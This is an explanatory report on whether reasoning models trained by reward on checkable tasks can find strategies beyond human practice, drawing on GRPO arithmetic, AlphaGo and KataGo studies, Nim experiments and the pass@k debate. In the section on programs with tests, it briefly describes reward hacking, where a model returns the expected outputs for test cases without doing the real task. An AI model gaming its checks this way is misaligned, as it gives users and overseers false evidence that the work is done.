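# Could reasoning models develop superhuman strategies in open-ended domains? The argument and the evidence beyond checkable tasks

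## What would count as a superhuman strategy, and which tasks are open-ended?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train one by trial and error. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the kind of attempt that passed more likely. The approach has gone furthest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists among the AI-assisted results of 2026 a disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture on unit distances and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations.

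In the board game Go, this sort of training produced methods that no human used, and some people expect it to do the same in forecasting, persuasion, diagnosis or the choice of what to research. Forecasts of very capable AI depend partly on that expectation, but the terms used to describe it are vague. A "superhuman strategy" could mean anything from a new idea to a very fast search, and "open-ended" could describe an unsolved equation or a short story.

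### How a model learns from a check

Developers first train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, adjusting its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) until it predicts them well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, calls the result a base model. The report uses a riddle to show what written reasoning adds to a model's answers. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then argued for it. A reasoning model went through the lines, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean.

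Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, turns a base model into a reasoning model. In an earlier form, a second model fitted to human preferences supplied the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that model with a simple checking function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as a matching answer, a passed test or an accepted formal proof. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

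In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described applying this training directly to a base model, with no worked solutions to imitate. The resulting model, R1-Zero, received reward for a correct final answer or for code that passed its tests, plus some for keeping to a set format. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million graded attempts. The average score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Apart from the format, the reward didn't depend on how the model reached its answer, so the model could learn methods people don't use.

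To see the mechanism in one training step, suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and only one passes. The passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the mean is 0.125. R1-Zero was trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the standard deviation for k passes in G attempts as √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √7/8, or 0.3307. The success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.3307, about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.3307, about −0.38.

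| Passes out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The optimiser then shifts the weights to make the passing attempt more likely and the failures less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same advantage, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. A rare success gets a large advantage because the calculation divides by the standard deviation. In a variant without this division, which Bay and Yearick analyse, the lone success would get +0.875 and each failure −0.125.

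If no attempt passes, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the check. Its weights may still change slightly, because many training methods include a separate penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect using 190 mathematics problems on which 512 attempts had either all passed or all failed. On those problems, the penalty dominated the update.

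Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight attempts, across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, all eight attempts will fail 99.2% of the time. This kind of training can therefore strengthen an unfamiliar method only after the method turns up by chance, and researchers dispute whether the training ever yields more than the base model would have found with enough attempts.

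To help a model with problems it never solves, Beliaev (2026), in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, supplied the opening of a correct solution, adjusted the opening's length during training to keep the success rate near 50%, and removed it before training ended. A small model trained this way solved 2.1 times as many unseen hard problems as one trained with plain GRPO using the same amount of compute. But the technique requires an existing solution (in this case, one written by another model), so it looks better suited to spreading known methods than to finding new ones.

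### Results, strategies and three tests

In this report, a result is superhuman if it is better than the best that people achieve, whatever the method. A superhuman strategy is an effective method that human experts did not use and would not readily have found.

A program can produce a new result without a new strategy. In 1996 a program called EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, which settled a question in logic open since the 1930s. Liu classes that proof with brute-force search because the computer proposed no new idea and worked through steps that a person with enough time could have taken. A system can also find a new route to a known result. Pharos, a system of AI agents that Liu helped to develop, spent 20 hours on the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in algebraic geometry that already had a proof, and found a different proof using jets, which record a function's derivatives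 up to a given order. To judge the novelty of that work, someone would have to examine the method.

Novelty could lie in the method of a proof or in a procedure. For example, a model looking for a fault in a program might run its checks in an order that no programmer would choose and end with an ordinary one-line repair. The repair alone wouldn't show what was new, so the evidence has to come from the record of what the model did. Novelty could also lie in a representation inside the model, a way of grouping cases that people have no word for, while the written reasoning stays in familiar terms. Finding that requires examining the network's internal activity. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) makes a related distinction between searching well within concepts that people supply and creating new concepts for reuse. It places systems such as The AI Scientist, which automates research projects,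 in the first category.

Wherever the candidate lies, three questions test it.

One test of a superhuman strategy is whether experts already knew the method. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by Erdős. One of them, number 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Number 728 was open, but Liu reports that known methods were enough to solve it, so only the result was new. A literature search can miss many methods that experts have only in drafts or in their heads. When OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

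One test of a superhuman strategy is whether experts could have found it with a hint. If a specialist hears "try number fields" and finishes the proof in an afternoon, the model has contributed a good choice of where to look, which is useful but less significant than a method beyond people's reach. This is hard to judge in hindsight, since almost any argument looks findable once it is in print. Beliaev's technique suggests a fairer test, which is to give experts who have not seen the solution longer and longer openings and record how much they need before they can finish. The more of the proof they need, the further they were from finding it themselves.

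More attempts by an ordinary method might explain a result. A method that works once in a thousand tries has a 99.3% chance of working at least once in 5,000 independent tries. Researchers track this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If an older model or a conventional search gets the same answer on the same budget, the number of attempts explains the success. Judging this properly requires knowing how many attempts failed, which an announcement of the result may not include.

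A strategy is superhuman only if the answer to all three questions is "no". The answer to the hint question will usually be a matter of degree, and reasonable experts may draw the line in different places.

### From a Lean proof to a research direction

A task is open-ended if there is no easy and reliable way to check the answer at the time of training. Deciding which unsolved conjecture to spend the next two years on is open-ended, but proving one is not, however hard it is, because a computer can check a proposed proof.

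Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five requirements for a usable check: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the score tracks quality closely, and the score ranks solutions as well as passing or failing them. Karpathy's *Verifiability* treats the task as something to practice, so the learner must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Tasks vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

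A proof in Lean meets nearly all of them. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. However long the proof is, the checker relies on a small core of trusted code. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

A program with tests is nearly as convenient, but tests cover only the cases that someone thought to write. A model may learn to score well on the tests without doing the real task, for example by returning the expected outputs for those cases. This is called reward hacking. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for AI systems, therefore requires checking programs that are almost certain to catch errors, and it rules out requests such as "make this game more fun". By its rough test, a task is clear enough if two experts who read only the description would write checkers that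 accept the same answers.

When a forecast resolves in six months, everyone will eventually agree on whether the event happened, but the answer is slow to arrive and nobody can rerun those six months. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had waited that long for its answers, the run would have taken 5,200 years, so anyone training a forecaster will want questions that have already resolved. Luck also makes a single forecast hard to score. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to an event that didn't happen may still have judged it well, and only a long series of forecasts can show this.

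A measured change of opinion is noisier. Researchers can ask people for their views before and after a conversation with a model and compare the change with that of a control group. Each participant can take part only once, because they cannot return to their earlier opinion for the next attempt. The result also measures only how far people's opinions moved, not whether the model argued honestly.

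There is no agreed measure of an essay's quality. Wei points out that checking an essay's facts can take longer than writing it, and the facts are the easier part to check. At ten minutes an essay, human grading on the scale of R1-Zero's training would take nearly 900,000 hours. Developers can instead use a rubric reward, a score from a model that grades the answer against a written list of criteria. This is fast enough for training, but it remains unclear whether a high score means a good essay.

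Choosing a research direction combines most of these problems. The payoff may take years, experts disagree about its value, and nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced. Liu notes that even in mathematics, it is hard to tell whether a partial result means anything.

The order is rough because the tasks face different kinds of obstacles. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates tasks in which missing information would settle the answer from tasks in which correctness depends on the reader. Medical diagnosis is in the first group because more tests can help. Creative writing is in the second, where Majumdar argues that no amount of added context can settle the answer. Forecasting doesn't fit neatly into either group because the missing fact does not exist yet.

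Preparation can also make a task easier to check. Wei observes that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check. *What reinforcement learning can teach language models about reasoning* (2025), from the university MBZUAI, presents a dataset of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables, with automatic checks designed for each domain.

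Researchers may be able to test for superhuman results on open-ended tasks even when checking each attempt is too slow or expensive for training. Comparing a model with people takes perhaps a few hundred forecasts or conversations, whereas R1-Zero's training took millions of graded attempts. Identifying the strategy behind a result is harder on these tasks than in a proof, which people can inspect line by line. A conversation that changed someone's mind may have worked because of the facts, the tone, the order of the points or patience.

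For tasks that allow no such training, Karpathy thinks skill can come only from imitation or from generalising what the model learned elsewhere. Improvement on kinds of task that were absent from training is called transfer. Where nobody can build a good enough reward, the case for superhuman strategy in open-ended work depends heavily on transfer.

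## Why expect trial and error to take a model past human practice?

In 2016 a program that had learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself beat one of the best players in the world, using moves that professionals had learned to avoid. Reasoning models also learn from reward, so some researchers expect them to go past human practice in the same way. Their argument has four premises.

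1. Imitation aims at the level of its examples. A model that learns to predict what people write or play scores best when it matches them, mistakes included.
2. A reward for outcomes sets no such level. It depends on whether the attempt succeeded, and a method that nobody has used can earn it.
3. A large search finds things that people missed, because people have tried only a small share of what is possible and mostly follow their teachers.
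4. Training makes the successful methods more frequent, so later attempts can build on them.

If all four hold in some domain, enough training should produce methods that no person has. The argument does not include an estimate of how much training that would take.

### What happened in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo from a policy network, which proposes moves, and a value network, which predicts the winner. The program learned first from thousands of expert games and then by playing against versions of itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one.

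Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Players knew the shape, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth line from the edge, which conceded more territory along the fourth line than conventional teaching considered acceptable. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won, so humans can sometimes play moves rated that improbable.

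AlphaGo could choose such a move because its policy network only guides a search. In programs of this family, each simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and U is a bonus for exploring it. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) gives a standard form of the bonus as c × P × √N/(1 + n), where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this move, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and P = 0.0001, an untried move has a bonus of 0.01 after 10,000 simulations and 0.1 after a million, while the bonus of a much-tried move shrinks towards zero. The search can therefore eventually try an unlikely move, and if the results are good, the move's high Q leads the search to choose it again.

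Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls move 37 decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But when KataGo, a free and stronger Go program, analyses the game, its estimate of who is winning hardly changes at move 37, and it rates other moves about as highly. A recent KataGo network gives the move roughly a 25% probability before any search, so a very large search is a poor explanation of the move. The sequences that follow it are fairly simple. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later, and AlphaGo judged this better than the professionals did.

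Professionals' adoption of moves from Go programs is better evidence than any single move. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes an early corner invasion that textbooks described as unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much strength outside. AlphaGo made the invasion work by leaving out some of the customary exchanges, and at least one professional soon tried it in an official game. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) measured such changes in the first eight moves in each corner, using nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most popular after strong Go programs were released rose from about 0% of play before 2017 to 18.7%. The four most common patterns together rose from 8–13% to 37%, so professionals' openings also became more alike.

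In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional Go moves. Quality was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016 and then rose, and players began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Memorised openings can't explain all of the improvement, because moves 21 to 50 also got better, and by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. The roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice improved too. Using a Go program to grade people who learned from Go programs is somewhat circular, but KataGo beats every professional, so its grades are hard to dismiss. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment in which Korean players without access to the programs during army service did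 not improve significantly, while their peers did.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found much less change. Beheim analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and concluded that AI had disturbed opening moves only modestly and briefly. But Beheim's main measures use the first two moves of the game, whereas Choi and colleagues followed eight moves in a corner. Both findings can be right if players still start in the same places and then continue differently.

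The new corner patterns nearly meet the definition of a superhuman strategy. Professionals had studied corners for centuries, yet the pattern that is now most common was almost absent from their games. People could still learn it from a program, but learning the patterns hasn't closed the gap in strength. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as KataGo more than 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*. He had a two-stone head start when he beat it 2–1 in 2026.

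Human games were a convenient starting point for AlphaGo, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did not need them. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Zero started from random play and beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had won every game against leading professionals, by 89 games to 11.

### From Go to language models

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the general case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that it cannot contain discoveries beyond present human understanding. In their example, a model that copied human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that copied it 300 years ago would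 have used Newton's mechanics. To get further, the model would have had to make predictions, act on them and observe the results. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way, over long streams of their own experience.

In their essay, Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as an exam result, a heart rate or the energy a building uses. If an expert instead scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert underrates, so human judgment still limits it. This narrows the second premise considerably, because reward removes the human limit only when it measures what happened. Much of the feedback that language models get on open-ended work is an opinion about the answer.

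They cite two systems as early signs, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1. AlphaProof, which proves formal mathematical statements, began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning. R1's developers said the model needed only the right incentives to develop its own problem-solving strategies. R1-Zero, the version that never saw worked solutions, looks like the language-model counterpart of AlphaGo Zero.

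Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, traces a similar progression from AlphaGo through AlphaProof to the company's general model, Gemini. He considers finding a new strategy in Go impressive, but says true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go, which he writes "will require something more".

Critics mostly accept the Go results but dispute that they extend to language models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, agree with several other 2025 studies that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies abilities the base model already has. Another objection is that reinforcement learning cannot work on tasks that don't meet Karpathy's conditions for practice, however well it worked in Go.

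### How well the analogy holds

Imitation alone can give superhuman results. Suppose ten experts each make mistakes, but in different positions. A model that learns their most common choice in every position will make fewer mistakes than any of them. A base model is also trained on a far wider range of text than any person has read. But imitation does little to make a model favor a method that is missing from its examples.

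Moreover, R1-Zero started from a base model that had learned by imitating human writing, so it resembles the AlphaGo of 2016 more than AlphaGo Zero. Early attempts at hard problems succeed only because of this training, but it also concentrates the attempts on methods that people already use.

The rules of Go settle who has won, so the reward is exact. It also ranks strategies, because a better plan beats a worse one. A check on a mathematical answer is nearly as exact but separates strategies much less well, since two correct solutions earn the same reward even if one is routine and the other contains an original idea. A new method earns more reward than familiar methods only on problems where they fail more often than it does. Open-ended tasks may have no adequate reward.

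Search is also easier in Go than in language. A Go player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, and a computer can play as many games as its owner will pay for. A language model chooses each of thousands of tokens from tens of thousands of options, and no search can cover that space. Instead, the model's sampling favors outputs that already have a high probability. A method with a 1-in-10,000 chance of appearing in each attempt would have appeared about 530 times in R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, while one with a 1-in-a-billion chance would very probably never have appeared.

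The largest difference may be in how gains build on one another. AlphaGo Zero's search picked better moves than its network would have picked alone. The network then learned to predict the search's choices, and the next search started from the improved network. It played against itself, so its opponent improved at the same rate and the games stayed close. A fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as a model improves. In more and more groups of attempts, every attempt passes, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Someone has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty, and to train a forecaster or a diagnostician, they would also need the answers.

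### Limits that appear even in games

Hwang and colleagues found that reward alone did not bring three small language models to human expert level at chess puzzles. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained on about 19,200 positions from online puzzles. In the more successful version, the reward for each move was the chance of winning after it, as estimated by a separate chess network that solves 95.4% of such puzzles. The language models levelled off at solving 25–30%, against 60–80% for human experts.

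To find the cause, the researchers gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position. None of the models answered any correctly. Training on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, made the models' written analysis fuller but did not raise the limit on their performance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess and that reward alone may be unable to supply it. The models were small and the training set was modest, so this is weak evidence about the largest systems. But it is consistent with how the training method works, since the method cannot reinforce behavior that a model never produces.

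In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model, LoGos, on more than 10 million Go positions with KataGo's analysis, mixed with long written reasoning about mathematics, code and other subjects. Reinforcement learning then raised its score on a test of choosing good moves from between 60% and 70% to 88.6%, compared with 87.8% for a program that imitates top amateurs and professionals. General models that received reinforcement learning without the Go training stayed below the 67.4% scored by a program that imitates beginners.

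LoGos is the first general language model to play at a professional level, but its reward made it a poor test of whether such a model can find new strategies. The reward came from KataGo's ranking of the moves:

| Move chosen by LoGos | Reward |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | up to 1.0 |
| KataGo's second or third choice | up to 0.8 |
| Fourth to tenth | up to 0.6 |
| Any other move, in the correct format | 0.1 |

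A brilliant move that KataGo had overlooked would have earned 0.1, the same as a blunder. Silver and Sutton's objection to expert scoring therefore also applies when the expert is a program. The training can bring a language model close to the engine but does not reward it for surpassing the engine. Strong amateurs reviewed 226 of the model's answers and found that 37 of the 218 correct moves came with a wrong explanation, so the written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how the model chose its moves.

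Even a program that learns from real wins and losses can miss a simple strategy. Zhou and Riis (*Machine Learning*, 2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, a game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The complete solution, known since 1901, is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column.

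With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the nine. The trained policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight. After more than 4 million simulations, the search had tried the winning move only about nine times (0.00021%). The exploration bonus, which can lead the search to an unlikely move in Go, did not help here. As the team added heaps, the value network got worse at telling won positions from lost ones. Its accuracy reached 90% with five heaps and passed 60% with six, but stayed near 50% with seven, no better than chance.

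Zhou and Riis trace the failure to parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. Seeing half a Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead, but in Nim one unseen heap can change who is winning. A network therefore gains almost nothing from learning part of the pattern, and its poor judgements then feed into the next round of games. The paper distinguishes a "champion", which wins from the usual starting position by steering the game towards familiar positions, from an "expert", which finds the best move in any position, and self-play rewards the champion. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program of the same type, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions, although a conventional chess program would typically find it almost at once.

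The Nim result comes from a small network trained with only 50 to 100 simulations per move, which limits how far it generalizes. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* reports that a network that also sees the previous position can learn a workable rule, so part of the problem is how the program represents the game. A reasoning model could also write out the binary sum step by step. Still, exact rules, unlimited practice and a final score were not enough for this network to learn a strategy that can be stated in one sentence.

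### What forecasts take from the argument

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects very rapid progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

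The main new evidence from Lifland and colleagues is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR put Anthropic's current rate of AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

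That figure covers research as a whole, so it includes any help that models give with judgement. It doesn't isolate that help, since a laboratory would also speed up if models only wrote and ran experiments that people had chosen. The group's earlier forecasts relied more openly on programming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, called METR's measure of the length of coding tasks that models can complete the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more measures, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers and the revenue of AI companies.

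An automated researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running, so the 2027 forecast depends on progress outside checkable tasks. It doesn't require strategies that people lack, because many fast copies of a model that chose experiments as well as a good scientist, using the usual methods, would meet the definition. The forecast about virtually all tasks depends far more on open-ended work, because it includes fields where coding speed helps little.

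Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviews 18 months of predictions. Todd found that AI experts' forecasts were too low, and that those of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) were even lower. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, was 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion in July.

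Progress on open-ended tasks did not contribute to the FrontierMath result. It may have contributed to revenue, since customers also pay for writing and advice, but they will pay for work that is merely cheaper or faster than a person's. Todd's record is a good reason to distrust low forecasts in general, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model can find a better way to choose a research direction or change someone's mind.

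## Does reinforcement learning create new strategies or select old ones?

The comparison with Go holds only if training by reward can give a language model methods it did not already have. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training mostly makes a base model use its better methods more often or can build methods that the base model would practically never have produced. Much of the evidence comes from having the base model and the trained model attempt the same problems many times, then comparing which problems each solves at least once.

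### Accuracy and coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of pass@k over its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves them with probabilities 0.5 and 0.01, and the trained model with probabilities 0.95 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
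|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.255 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.488 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 128 | 0.862 | 0.500 |
| 1,024 | nearly 1 | 0.500 |

The trained model is almost twice as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it once each has had five attempts, because training removed the small chance of solving the second problem.

Researchers don't know the true success rate p, so they draw n attempts, count the c successes and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. When k equals n, one success is enough to count the problem as solved. "The base model can't solve this" means only that it didn't within a certain number of attempts. If there are no successes in 1,024 attempts, p could still be as high as 0.29% (at 95% confidence), or about 1 in 340.

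Guessing can also inflate pass@k. Answers in the AIME school competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. With four-option multiple choice, 16 attempts would be enough to solve 99%. A high pass@k is therefore weak evidence of ability unless the answers are hard to guess or someone has checked the reasoning.

### The dispute of 2025

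*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found roughly the same pattern in real models as the table shows. The study compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the AIME of 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, while its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

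Guessing explains little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests.

They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' reach. The evidence for that stronger claim is weaker. One test measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, but it covered only two problems. The loss of coverage was also small in some of their runs. When they compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on new problems from the same source was 69.1% for the base model and between 67.0% and 69.7% after training. On an easier set, all six ended slightly above the base model. Continuing one of the runs to 450 steps did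 lower pass@256 on the same-source problems to 63.9%, but that run still used only about 460,000 graded attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero.

The same team tested a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. It solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts both had. So a model of that size could learn better methods, and the difficulty was finding them without a teacher.

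The main reply came the same year in *ProRL*, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), they argued that prolonged training let the model solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve under extensive sampling. That left open whether the longer training had created new strategies or only amplified solutions too rare to have been sampled.

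*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the sceptical finding to tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns. It compared 14 base models of 3 to 35 billion parameters with their released versions on three benchmarks. In 36 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, the base model benefited more than the released version from being allowed up to 128 attempts. On a simulated shopping website, the base version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 failed all 128 attempts on 12.4% of the tasks, against 44.0% for the released version.

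Larger base models also caught up with their released versions in fewer attempts on that benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter base model still hadn't caught up after 128 attempts, while the 31-billion one needed about three. If that trend continued, it would matter a great deal for the biggest systems. But this is not a clean test of reasoning models, because the released versions had other training besides reinforcement learning, and Oh and colleagues ran them with extended reasoning switched off. The base models also had a special prompt and more forgiving tool formats, which made the released versions perform worse.

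### Which methods the models use

A pass@k score shows which problems a model solved but not how. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also examined the methods the model used. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 48,000 mathematics problems, using about 1.6 million attempts. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, they collected 16 responses from the original model and 16 from the trained one.

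A second language model described the "reasoning route" of each response, meaning how the response represented the problem and its main idea. It then grouped the descriptions without seeing which model had written the response or whether the answer was right. Simplifying an expression and searching through every case count as different routes, but a change in notation or an arithmetic slip does not make a new route.

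After training, the average number of distinct routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (95% confidence interval for the drop, 0.38 to 0.78). One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list whose positions are at least a given distance apart. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight kept a sorted list and used binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving the range. Six compared all pairs, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

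Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses (487 of 3,840) used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. One task was to find where one pattern occurs close to another in a text. The base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 responses, whereas 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search. Binary search is a better method for this task, but it is a standard textbook method, and the base model had used it in half of its responses to the other question. Training had extended a familiar method to a problem where the base model hadn't used it.

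Sixteen responses are also too few to show that the base model never takes a route. A route that it takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second batch of responses from the base model would contain some routes absent from the first, so training can't account for all of the 12.7%.

Cheng and colleagues measured coverage with far more attempts, 1,024 per problem. They compared three trained models with their starting models on six benchmarks. Two were versions of Qwen, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and programming, and the third was a version of Google's Gemma 3. Pass@1024 fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but some of the changes depend on too few correct answers to interpret. On the 2024 AIME, the mathematics-trained Qwen never solved two questions that its base model had solved, but the base model had solved one of them only three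 times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once.

The clearest exception was BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles in which a model must move coloured boxes to their targets. Qwen had trained only on mathematics, but its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. When the programming problems were added to its training, pass@1024 reached 67%. Gemma's coverage rose from 16% to 30%, though its single-attempt accuracy fell. In one puzzle, the blue box had to be moved to a neighbouring square first. Gemma never solved it in 1,024 attempts before training but solved it 749 times afterwards, far too large a change to be luck.

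Training could also make a model lose a good method. One programming problem asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Sorting the list first makes this fast, and the base model produced a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, every program it produced ran out of time, even though accuracy on the benchmark that included this problem rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

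To explain how the same training can do both, Cheng and colleagues model an answer as two stages. The model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, so its chance of success on a problem is

P(success) = Σ P(choose strategy z) × P(succeed using z)

where the sum runs over the strategies that can work for that problem. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove what happens on a new problem if training goes on long enough. The model keeps the strategies that paid off most on similar training problems, in their original proportions, and drops the others.

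Suppose only one strategy solves a puzzle, and it always succeeds, but the base model chooses it only once in 10,000 attempts. Pass@1024 is then 9.7%. If training eliminates strategies that had 99% of the probability and this one survives, its share grows a hundredfold to 1%, and pass@1024 rises to almost 100%. If training eliminates the working strategy, pass@1024 falls to zero. Coverage can therefore rise steeply, as it did on BoxNet, without the model gaining a new strategy. The theory can't show that this happened on BoxNet, because it assumes a fixed library of strategies and so can't represent a new one.

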